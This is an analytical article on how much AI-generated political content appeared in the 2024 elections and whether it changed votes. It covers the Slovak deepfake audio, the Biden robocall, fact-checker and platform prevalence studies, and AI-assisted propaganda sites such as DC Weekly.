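# What the 2024 elections showed about the net effect of AI-generated political content

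## What did people fear from AI in the 2024 elections, and what would count as an effect?

More than 60 countries, home to over half of the world's population, held elections in 2024 (Munich Security Conference, 2024). These were the first large round of national elections after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, into general use. Many officials, researchers and journalists expected AI-made fakes to mislead voters on a large scale. Most of the organizations that later looked for such damage found no election result that AI had measurably changed. AI content can be plentiful and change few votes, and a fake that changes no votes can still harm the person it depicts. So the finding does not mean that there was little AI content or that it did little harm, though people often confuse these claims.

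AI-generated political content means text, images, audio or video about an election that a generative AI system made wholly or largely, whether or not it deceives anyone. A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, so a campaign leaflet drafted by a chatbot is AI-generated political content but not a deepfake. A cheap fake is misleading content made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or relabelling real footage.

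### The predictions

The World Economic Forum surveyed 1,490 experts from business, government, academia and civil society in autumn 2023 for *The Global Risks Report 2024*, published that January. They rated misinformation and disinformation the most severe of 34 global risks over the next two years. The definition they were given covered all kinds of false information and did not mention AI. A separate question asked which risks were most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, and 53% chose AI-generated misinformation and disinformation, second to extreme weather at 66%. News coverage soon conflated the two answers. A typical headline, from Commercial Risk, was *AI-driven disinformation tops WEF's global risk list as elections loom*. The same experts ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" only 29th over two years.

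The World Economic Forum's report argued that easy-to-use AI tools had removed the need for specialist skill to make false material, and that such material would become harder to trace and easier to tailor to particular groups. Its worst scenarios concerned legitimacy more than vote totals. It warned that unrest could follow, whoever won, if enough people doubted that an election was honest. Business leaders, whom the Forum surveyed separately, ranked false information of any kind first among national risks in India, sixth in the United States and 22nd in South Africa.

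Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences (Calvet-Bademunt, 2025, *The AI Election Panic*). In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) collected similar forecasts, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon", and cited a large survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Simon and Altay themselves had been sceptical before the elections, arguing that mass persuasion is difficult whatever tools a campaign uses.

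The public was worried too. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, surveyed 1,000 US adults in August 2023 and found that 83.4% were concerned about AI misinformation in the coming presidential election (38.8% somewhat and 44.6% very concerned). This figure doesn't show how many people expected AI to change votes, because the question was whether AI "could be used" to spread misinformation. Someone who expected many fakes but no effect on the result could truthfully have answered "very concerned".

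The worry did not seem to come from using the technology either, since people who had tried a generative AI tool were about as likely to be concerned as people who had not. Those who followed news about AI more often were more likely to be concerned, and the odds of concern were 47% higher among people who got such news from television. Yan and colleagues do not claim that television caused the fear, since its viewers were also older. Their survey came before the two incidents that commentators cited most, the Slovak recording of September 2023 and the New Hampshire robocall of January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice.

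### The Slovak recording

Slovakia voted on 30 September 2023. The main contenders were Smer, the party of the former prime minister Robert Fico, who promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and Progressive Slovakia, a pro-European liberal party led by Michal Šimečka. Two days before the vote, as a legal ban on election coverage and campaigning began, an audio clip of just over two minutes appeared on the messaging app Telegram, accompanied by still photographs. In it, Šimečka and the investigative journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes in Roma villages, but the conversation had never happened.

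The International Press Institute's *Fake voices of Europe* reconstructs the day. The file's metadata puts its creation at 10:04. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram followers, and at 15:05 the former member of parliament Peter Marček posted it on Facebook. Tódová's newspaper called it a hoax within the hour. The police issued a warning at 16:41, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published a full analysis shortly before 22:00.

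The number of people who heard it is uncertain, partly because nobody could count private messages or chain emails. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) found about 13,000 views on Harabin's channel and 50,000 through Marček's posts, and quotes an AFP fact-checker's total of more than 100,000. In *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (The Times, 2023), an analyst put the audience in the hundreds of thousands.

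Smer won with 22.94% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 17.96%. The Times had phrased its headline as a question, but within weeks The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated as fact that the fake had "swung" the election.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reply that this account leaves out most of what explains Fico's victory. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and over half already believed false stories about election manipulation. Pro-Kremlin outlets had been active for more than a decade. Many Slovaks felt a long-standing kinship with Russia, and support for Ukraine was declining. They argue that the result looked like an upset because distrustful Fico supporters had refused to talk to pollsters, so the polls understated Smer's vote.

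The polls support the deepfake story less than they first appear to. According to The Slovak Spectator, an exit poll put Progressive Slovakia ahead by 23.5% to 21.9%. But exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so this one would already include any votes the clip had changed. The gap between the exit poll and the count is a polling error and isn't evidence of the clip's effect. Polls from before 28 September are a better comparison. The last Ipsos poll, as reported in Reuters' *Slovak SMER party's lead shrinks as rival PS jumps*, had Smer ahead by 20.6% to 19.8%. Smer's lead in the election was about four points larger, which is roughly the biggest difference that chance alone is likely to produce in a poll of 1,000 people. Deloy (2023), in *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia*, says the polls had forecast Smer's victory, though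 the margin was larger than expected.

Nearly three million people voted, and Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. To account for that whole lead, the clip would have had to move some 74,000 people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or almost three-quarters of its audience if its 100,000 views came from 100,000 different people. A much smaller effect could have mattered to Fico's likely coalition, which had 79 of the 150 seats. Its smallest member, the Slovak National Party, had cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 20,000 votes. There is no evidence, however, that such an effect occurred.

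Tomáš Valášek, a vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, told The Times that his party had done better than its rival among undecided voters in the last days of the campaign. His account deserves some weight because his party lost and had good reason to blame a fake. Veronika Hincová Frankovská, of the fact-checking organisation Demagog SK, suggested in the same article that the clips might instead have brought the party's opponents out to vote. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* takes up that idea and asserts that the fake played a key role, but concedes that a lack of data makes its analysis speculative.

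The clip could most plausibly have helped Fico by mobilising voters, but nobody has measured this. De Nadal and Jančárik show that the election result can be explained without the clip, but they neither show nor claim that it had no effect. They point out that encrypted messaging hides much of a fake's reach, that politicians shared this one, and that low trust made the country unusually receptive. Low trust could also have limited the clip's effect, because the people most likely to believe it already thought the election was rigged and needed the least persuading.

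### From a fake to a vote

For an item to change a result, somebody has to make it and people have to see it. Some of those people must not have decided already; some of the undecided must believe it, and some of the believers must then act on it at the ballot. Exposure is the name for the stage at which people actually see an item, as distinct from its being online or in somebody's outbox. Each stage loses people, and the losses multiply:

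votes changed = people exposed × share undecided × share of those who believe it × share of believers who act on it

The Slovak case illustrates how a clip with a large audience can change only a small number of votes. The National Democratic Institute's *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* estimated that 22% of Slovak voters were undecided in July. If the clip reached 100,000 people, of whom the same share were undecided, and half of the undecided believed it, and one in ten of those believers voted differently because of it, then it changed 1,100 votes. The last two proportions are guesses, and the real audience may have been several times larger.

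"Undecided" has to include people who know which party they prefer but not whether they will vote. Otherwise the chain leaves out mobilisation. When a fake reaches someone who already agrees with its message, its likely effect is to reinforce their view. That adds a vote if the person would otherwise have stayed at home, but not if they would have voted the same way anyway.

People can easily overestimate how much a belief affects what someone does. Simon and Altay cite research showing that fact-checking reliably corrects false beliefs but has a negligible influence on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. If correcting a false belief rarely changes a vote, creating one may rarely do so either. A survey showing that many people believed a deepfake would therefore not show that its target lost votes because of it.

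Some harms lie outside the chain. The clip attributed invented words to Tódová, which was a harm whether or not it changed any votes, and in January 2024 a prosecutor declined to open the investigation she had asked for. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist quoted by The Times, also worried that once fakes are common, it will be hard to prove that a compromising recording is real. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated, which can arise even when no fake exists.

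### Three routes to a net effect near zero

The net effect is how much all AI-generated content, taken together, changed an election compared with what would have happened without AI. It can be near zero because voters saw little of the content, because what they saw persuaded few of them, or because rival campaigns moved similar numbers of votes in opposite directions. The final tally may look the same in each case, but the implications for the next election differ. If few voters saw the content, the effect could grow if distribution improves. If rival campaigns cancelled each other out, they might not do so next time, because one side could have better tools or fewer scruples.

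To test whether people saw little AI-generated political content, a researcher needs records of how many different people each item reached and, ideally, how those people leaned beforehand. View counts are a poor substitute because one person can account for several views. To test persuasion, the researcher needs an experiment that compares how people vote in a randomly chosen group that sees the material and another group that doesn't. If the groups differ only by chance beforehand, a difference afterwards is evidence of an effect. Offsetting effects are harder to detect because the researcher must estimate the effect of each side's material separately before combining the estimates.

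Experiments on ordinary campaigning can measure some effects but miss others. Simon and Altay describe an analysis of 40 field experiments which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on feelings towards the candidates. Because they removed both sides' advertisements at once, this result alone cannot show whether the advertisements had no effect on opinion or had effects that cancelled out. A third experiment, an eight-month campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters, did detect small effects on turnout. A study of a few thousand people could easily have missed them and reported no measurable effect.

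### Why the usual numbers answer different questions

Much of the evidence about AI in elections consists of incident counts. An incident database lists known cases, usually gathered from news reports, and can show what people have tried and where. The AI Incident Database, for instance, has an entry headed "Deepfake Recordings Allegedly Influence Slovakian Election", which includes the Times article. The entry would count as one incident whether the audience was 13,000 or a million. Such a list misses cases that no journalist noticed, so it cannot give the total amount of AI content, let alone its effect.

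Prevalence is the share of a defined body of content that is AI-generated, and it depends heavily on which content is counted. Kőváry Sólymos searched public Facebook pages, public groups and verified profiles for the last week of September 2023 and found only 47 posts containing "Tódová" or the word for "wiretap". About 20 of them concerned the fake, and several of those were debunking it. The search understated the clip's spread because the clip had circulated mainly through personal accounts, which the search tool did not cover. Even a correct share would not show how many people saw the material, since a fake with a million viewers counts the same as one with none.

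Finding out whether AI-generated content changed votes requires a causal estimate, which compares what happened with what would have happened without that content. Experiments make this comparison possible by randomly assigning who sees the content. In a real election, researchers often rely on polls instead, but the Slovak case shows that a gap between the polls and the result proves little. Undecided voters, people who refuse to answer pollsters and sampling error can all produce such a gap even if a deepfake had no effect.

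## How much AI-generated political content was there?

Estimates of how common AI-generated political content was in 2024 range from under 1% to about 12%, but they conflict less than they seem to because researchers measured different things. Some counted fakes that had drawn attention or calculated the share of known falsehoods that involved AI. One team ran detection software over nearly 25 million posts, most of which nobody had called false.

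### Cases that drew attention

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research group at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published three reports on AI and elections in 2024. In May it reported examples of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, or 17%. According to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024), the 112 included votes still "forthcoming in 2024" as well as those held since January 2023. There had been little time for interference to appear in elections that were still months away.

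CETaS then followed the British, French and European Parliament elections through June and July. It found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK campaign and 11 in the other two combined, according to The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). In November, CETaS reported "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" in the US campaign, as quoted in a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). Some of that increase is to be expected, since the United States has about five times the UK's population and its campaign lasted far longer than the UK's six weeks.

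CETaS found its cases largely through other people's reporting. Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the centre had monitored "open-source literature" about AI in the UK election (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). Most of the incidents he describes come from news organisations such as the BBC and Channel 4. He doesn't say how many views a case needed to count as viral, so another team could not expect to reach the same count of 16. Stockwell called for researchers to have better access to the platforms' data in UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024).

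A count of viral cases also leaves out material that people produced in bulk and hardly anyone read. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), an article by CETaS staff, describes CopyCop, an operation that used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to weaken British support for Ukraine. Many of the articles still contained the operators' instructions to the chatbot and attracted little engagement.

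The total depends heavily on a study's counting rules. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) identified 14 AI cases in France alone from 482 news articles, more than CETaS found in the French and European elections together. But DGAP started in January rather than June, and it included uses such as parody and voter profiling. Counting rules also affect the totals in larger collections, one of 78 cases and another of 215 incidents.

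CETaS's count of 16 cases is still decent evidence for a narrower conclusion, that few fakes became famous. A fake that reached millions of British voters in public would probably have caught a reporter's attention.

### Shares of what fact-checkers examined

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, supplied the best-known percentage. In spring 2024, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that AI-made election content was not yet appearing on a large scale. That December, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) reported that "ratings on AI content related to elections, politics and social topics" made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections. These included elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, Brazil, the UK and the European Union.

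The ratings came from outside fact-checking organisations that worked with Meta, so Clegg's figure is a share of the items that fact-checkers had examined and found misleading, not a share of all posts or views. It would normally leave out a harmless AI-made cartoon of a candidate, as well as a deepfake that no fact-checker had reviewed.

As Clegg words it, Meta's percentage divides AI items about elections, politics and social topics by all fact-checked misinformation, which would include false health claims, for example. Dividing by political misinformation alone would have given a higher percentage. Clegg does not give the number of ratings, so nobody outside the company can work out how much higher.

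Meta's rules also generally exempted politicians' own posts and advertisements from fact-checking, so a misleading AI-made picture published by a candidate would usually not have counted. The US figure cannot be repeated for the 2026 midterm elections, because Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking programme and rely on notes written by users instead.

Demand may have been greater than the 1% suggests. Clegg says that in the month before the US election, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Vance, Harris, Walz or Biden. Many of those requests may have been jokes, and one person can make dozens, but some of the pictures would presumably have ended up on Facebook if Meta had generated them. Clegg also says that fake videos about the US election, which American intelligence agencies linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram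 rather than on Meta's apps, so Meta's low figure is not much of a guide to those platforms.

Other fact-checkers found similar shares. Simon and Altay cite Logically Facts, which found AI in about 23 of its 1,695 fact-checks (1.35%), and an estimate from Bangladesh that deepfakes were 1.9% of the content fact-checkers examined. In India, Google's Project Shakti put the share of AI-related stories at 2%, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's Experiments with AI in the 2024 Elections*. This agreement makes it less likely that Meta's number was merely convenient for Meta, but all these figures share a weakness because fact-checkers choose what to check.

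The News Literacy Project, an American educational organisation, found a larger share. It catalogued around 1,000 examples of misinformation about the US presidential election, and about 6%, or some 60, involved generative AI, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. The share was probably larger partly because the catalogue excluded falsehoods unrelated to the election. Even so, the most common trick by far was to take a real picture or quotation out of context, which needs no AI.

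Garimella and Chauchard persuaded nearly 500 people in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, to donate about two million messages from their WhatsApp groups. They examined by hand the 1,858 messages that WhatsApp had labelled as forwarded many times, and found AI-made content in fewer than two dozen, or about 1%. Because they chose messages that had spread widely, whether true or false, instead of relying on fact-checkers, theirs is the closest of these figures to the share of AI-made content in what ordinary people were passing on.

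The messages in the study date from August to October 2023, months before India's 2024 national election, though people quote it as a finding about that election. The researchers kept monitoring after October and reported no significant rise in AI-generated content. The study covered only images and video, so it would have missed cloned voices and chatbot-written text. It would also have missed any AI-made picture realistic enough to pass a human inspection.

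India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit has the opposite selection bias. The public sends it suspicious recordings over WhatsApp, so the proportion of fakes among them would overstate how common fakes are elsewhere. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2024), the unit describes reviewing hundreds of audio and video files and finding AI in them to varying degrees.

### Election posts on X

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, looked for AI-made content whether or not anyone had complained about it. They used software to classify the text and images in 24.7 million posts about the US presidential election, published by 3.1 million accounts between 1 July and 30 September 2024. The software flagged 12.33% of the images and 1.37% of the texts as AI-made. About 23% of the accounts that posted images had posted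 at least one flagged image.

The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each of the 2.5 million images was AI-generated, yes or no. It gave a usable answer for about 90% of them. To identify AI-generated texts, they trained a smaller language model on thousands of examples. Half were posts people wrote about the 2020 election, before ChatGPT existed, and half were imitations by four AI models.

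Both detectors had an F1 score of 0.96 on the researchers' own test sets. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are AI-made with the share of AI-made items that the detector flags, and a perfect score is 1. But half of each test set was AI-made, and the share among election posts on X was far lower. When AI-made posts are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

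A worked example shows the size of the problem. Assume that each detector misjudged 4% of AI-made items and 4% of human-made ones. This is an illustration, not a rate that Chen and colleagues measured on the election posts. Then:

share flagged = 0.96 × true AI share + 0.04 × true human share

A flagged share of 12.33% for the images implies that about 9% were actually AI-made and that nearly a third of the flags were mistakes. The equation gives no sensible answer for the texts, because the detector would have flagged 4% of the posts even if none were AI-written, almost three times the share it did flag.

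So the text detector must have wrongly flagged human posts much less often than that, but the 1.37% figure is still in doubt. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of human posts, the true share of AI-written posts would be about 0.4%, and people would have written most of the flagged posts. The true share could also be higher than 1.37%, since a detector may miss AI text that someone has edited, or text from a model that wasn't covered in its training. The image figure is more reliable. "Roughly a tenth" is a fair reading of it if GPT-4o did as well on the memes and campaign graphics of X as it did on the test images, many of which came from online galleries of AI art.

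Chen and colleagues also report that 10% of image sharers accounted for 80% of the AI-made images, and 3% of text sharers for 80% of the AI-made texts. The study's totals show that these cannot be percentages of the people who shared AI content. The detector flagged about 339,000 texts from 170,980 accounts. If 3% of those accounts had posted 80% of the texts, the other 166,000 accounts would have posted only 68,000, fewer than one each.

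The numbers do fit if the percentages refer to everyone who posted text or images. In that case, the 3% is about 93,000 accounts, more than half of those with flagged text, and the 10% is about 38,000 accounts, or 43% of those with a flagged image. Most people on X posted no AI content, but no tiny group posted nearly all of it. By contrast, 0.1% of users shared almost 80% of the fake news on Twitter in 2016. False alarms would also spread flagged text widely, since they would fall on all sorts of accounts.

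The political lean of the heaviest spreaders differed between AI images and AI text. The researchers defined "superspreaders" as the top 1% of regular AI sharers, ranked by how many AI posts they made and how often others reposted them. Of the 128 image superspreaders, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and 40 had no clear affiliation. Among the text superspreaders, 77 leaned right and 74 left.

The rightward lean in images seems to be real, although it rests on 88 accounts. The text group gives some reason to doubt that the lean only reflects X's most popular political accounts in general. That group was evenly split, and if many of its flags were false alarms, it is close to a sample of popular political accounts of any kind. The data stop five weeks before election day, so they cannot show whether the pattern held until then.

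### Why under 1% and 12% can both be true

The figures from Meta and X don't contradict each other, because they are shares of different things. Chen and colleagues counted every AI-made image in posts about the election, including flattering portraits, obvious jokes and decoration. Meta counted AI items among the claims that fact-checkers had found misleading. A platform could be full of flattering or joking AI-made pictures of candidates while nearly all the lies that deceived people were old photographs with false captions.

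Even within a single study, most of the gap between estimates can come from which total the count is divided by. The roughly 275,000 flagged images on X were 12% of the images that GPT-4o could judge, but equal to about 1% of all 24.7 million posts, most of which had no image.

The low figures therefore support the claim that AI played a small part in the misinformation that fact-checkers dealt with in 2024, but not the broader claim that there was little AI-generated political content. Such content was common at least on X. Stockwell argues that AI did not affect results mainly because there was little AI content and its audience largely agreed with it already. His point about volume holds for viral misleading content, which is what CETaS counted.

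### After 2024

None of these studies measured how many people saw the material. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the vote on 28 April. They found that 5.9% of the images were AI-made, with shares of 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. They call all the AI-made images deepfakes, but many were illustrations or simple logo edits that didn't show a real person doing anything.

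The drop from 12% to 5.9% doesn't show that AI images became rarer, because the two studies covered different countries and platforms and used different detectors. The Canadian study also left out reposts and, on X, accounts with fewer than 100 followers. Its detector appears to have been more conservative than GPT-4o. On a hand-checked sample from the same platforms, it wrongly flagged under 1% of real images but missed about 22% of AI-made ones. Correcting for both errors would raise the overall share from 5.9% to about 6.6%.

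Images from right-leaning accounts were again flagged as AI-made more often (9.2%) than those from left-leaning accounts (3.9%). Part of this gap reflects where people post. More than half of the left-leaning posts came from Bluesky, where AI images were rare on both sides (1.95% for the left and 1.71% for the right), while almost all the right-leaning posts came from X. On X alone, the gap narrows to 9.7% for the right and 6.5% for the left. A language model inferred each account's politics from five recent posts, and often could not determine them.

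AI-made images were 7.9% of the image posts collected from X but received only 0.5% of the views, so they averaged far fewer views than real images. Those the researchers classed as politically harmful received 0.1%, although only 49.4% of the AI-made images were benign or non-political (the paper says "most"). The rest attacked people, promoted parties or conspiracy theories, or imitated news photographs, and they mostly came from accounts with few followers. The imitation news photographs were less common but drew more views than the other political categories, apart from benign satire and symbolism.

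One week of data from Canada shows that a count of posts can overstate exposure more than tenfold, which is a reason not to read the 12% on X as 12% of what voters saw. The Canadian data cannot establish how many people saw AI content in the United States a year earlier.

Evidence from other elections in 2025 is more about new kinds of misuse than about volume. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes fakes that were harder to debunk, financial scams, and attempts to reduce turnout.

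## What was the content used for, and what did AI add?

A count of AI-made items does not distinguish a forged speech from a cartoon of a smiling candidate. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tried to make that distinction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024). They reviewed all 78 cases in the WIRED AI Elections Project, the magazine's list of known AI uses in the year's elections, and judged whether each was meant to deceive. For the deceptive cases, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

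### Intent and cost

Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. They counted a case as deceptive if, for example, it showed a candidate saying something the candidate had never said. They counted parodies, chatbots' wrong answers to genuine questions, and open campaign uses, such as translating a speech, as non-deceptive. In 22 cases, candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning, and in 19 of those they seemed to be trying to improve their campaign material.

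The essay first stated that most AI use was not deceptive. Kapoor and Narayanan later corrected this, because only 39 of the 78 cases, exactly half, were non-deceptive. "Most" is true only if the count leaves out four financial scams that used politicians' likenesses, which raises the share to 39 of 74, or 53%. Even then, reclassifying a few cases would reverse the result. Non-deceptive uses can also be harmful, since a chatbot can give a voter the wrong information without any intent to deceive.

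For the cost test, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor would charge to make similar content. Their estimate was no more than a few hundred dollars in every deceptive case. One video on WIRED's list turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. They also point to cheap fakes, such as a speech by Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi that somebody edited to remove the word "not", so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. They conclude that AI has not fundamentally changed political misinformation, which they think depends more on demand than on supply.

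### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election". The caller ID showed the household number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair. Fortune (2024) reported that she was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls.

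The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, reconstructed the operation in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 on a Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The magician said the audio had taken 20 minutes and $1 to make, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024).

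Sources differ on the size of the campaign because they count different things. Kramer asked a broadcasting company for about 25,000 calls, and the company had started 9,581 by 7:12 on Sunday evening. Kramer told investigators that the calls went to 5,000 registered Democrats. The FCC based its fine on 3,000 calls with a false caller ID, at $1,000 each, and doubled the total, as CyberScoop explains. None of these figures shows how many people listened to the message.

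The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, which is an offence whether or not a call uses AI. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, WBUR (2024) reported. Three companies, including Lingo, settled a civil case that a court order later concluded, according to the League of Women Voters. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

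Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a voice impersonator could have made the recording about as easily. They are probably right about the price. AI mainly allowed a street magician with no talent for impressions to make a passable imitation of Biden's voice in just over an hour. AI played no part in obtaining the phone list or finding a company willing to dial thousands of numbers, and without them the recording would have reached nobody.

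They are less convincing when they write that the call could work only on someone who believed the president was personally phoning to discourage them from voting. American campaigns often send recorded messages from politicians, so a listener only had to believe that Biden had made the recording.

### The Taylor Swift images

During the campaign, Donald Trump shared images on his platform, Truth Social, suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Many news outlets blamed AI. Kapoor and Narayanan found that several pictures of young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts were AI-made and came from a post labeled "satire", while two others were real photographs of a Trump supporter who also liked Swift. The most important picture showed Swift in front of an American flag with a caption urging people to vote for Trump. It was fabricated, but they could not tell whether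 its maker had used AI or ordinary editing software.

This set easily passes the cost test, because anyone with Photoshop could add a slogan to a photograph of Swift, and a campaign could hand out T-shirts at a rally and photograph the people who put them on. Intent is also hard to code here. Whoever made the T-shirt pictures may have meant them as a joke, while the person who passed them on used them to imply real support. A coder has to decide whose intent determines whether the image is satire or deception.

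### A database with a darker picture

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research organisation based in Switzerland, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) analysed 215 incidents from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. Eighty per cent of the countries had at least one incident, and 69% of the incidents "were described as having a harmful role". Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents, foreign actors produced 20%, and 46% had no known source.

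IPIE's press release, *IPIE Report Shows Widespread Use of GenAI Incidents* (2025), says the data come from global media and refers to incidents "portrayed as" harmful. The 69% therefore appears to reflect how reports presented each case, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan judged what the people behind the content intended. A cruel parody or a chatbot's wrong answer about voting could count as non-deceptive by their rule and harmful by IPIE's.

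Both results could be true of a single list. Kapoor and Narayanan classed 39 of their 78 cases as deceptive. If news reports had presented those 39 and 15 of the others as harmful, the harmful share would be about 69%. The actual lists differ, and IPIE's is almost three times as long.

People have misread the IPIE figures in both directions. IPIE judged only 38% of the incidents involving parties and candidates beneficial, or about 20 of some 54, according to *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* by CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups. Yet a New York Times article, reprinted as *AI is starting to wear down democracy* (Oman Observer, 2025), cites the 25% of incidents that came from candidates as proof that "not all uses were nefarious". CIVICUS makes the opposite mistake by calling all 215 incidents disinformation.

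Uneven reporting distorts both lists. India and the United States had 30 incidents each in IPIE's data and some small countries had one, which CIVICUS attributes partly to thinner press coverage. Journalists have more reason to write about a forged speech than about a chatbot-translated leaflet, and DGAP points out that campaigns have little incentive to disclose such uses. This probably makes the deceptive and harmful shares too high. Undetected fakes are also missing, which has the opposite effect, so neither 50% nor 69% is a reliable estimate for AI-generated political content as a whole.

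Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, tried to avoid relying on news. Their team at New York University asked American political consultants to submit AI-made material, but received very little. Research assistants then searched Meta's and Google's political ad archives by hand for the label "digitally created". They ended up with 71 examples, many of which had already made national news.

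Brennen and colleagues argue that the data are too limited for confident verdicts, including the claim in Kapoor and Narayanan's subtitle that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". But they agree that the known cases show no widespread use of AI to deceive American voters. Tuquero reports that most of the deepfakes in a broader collection at Purdue University, which included posts by ordinary users, were satire.

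### Volume, speed and language

A few hundred dollars is little to pay for one fake, but it adds up for an operation that publishes around the clock. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines one such operation, DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. On 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators revealed the date by carelessly publishing some of the model's notes, one of which described an article as favouring Trump and the Republicans.

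The researchers collected 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. They based the earlier rate on the site's busier months, leaving out a slump just before the switch that would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as hiring staff.

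Over the whole period the site averaged about 94 articles a day. Paying people to rewrite that many, even at $10 each, would cost more than $300,000 a year. AI gave the operators text that a search engine would not match to another site, translated from Russian where necessary and slanted as they wished. It did not make the site's articles cheaper, though, because copying them had cost almost nothing.

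The evidence that AI also broadened the site's coverage is mixed. Wack and colleagues used a topic model, which estimates how much of an article concerns each of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each article:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that concerns topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and one that divides its attention evenly among many topics scores high. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%, although the paper calls the new figure "almost twice" the old one. But this average measures how much each article mixes topics, so a site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence, as is a second analysis that found more coverage of guns and crime even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

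To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and asked participants how far they agreed with the main claim of the one they read. Readers of articles from both periods agreed substantially more than people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website about equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles from each period, the experiment could have missed a small loss of persuasiveness, but a large loss is unlikely.

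None of this establishes how many people read the site. DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted fictions and think the AI-written news served mainly to make the site look genuine. An item-by-item cost test would miss this use, because no single one of those news articles needs to deceive anyone about anything important.

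Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan for *Generative Propaganda* and found other advantages of this kind. One Indian influencer said that operators still paid people to post because labour was cheap, but used ChatGPT to vary the captions so that fact-checkers would not spot a coordinated campaign. In Taiwan, clumsy conversion from the simplified characters used in mainland China had long helped investigators recognise foreign operations, and AI helps operators avoid those mistakes. Consultants and content farms could also use AI to turn text into video, which fact-checkers find harder to trace.

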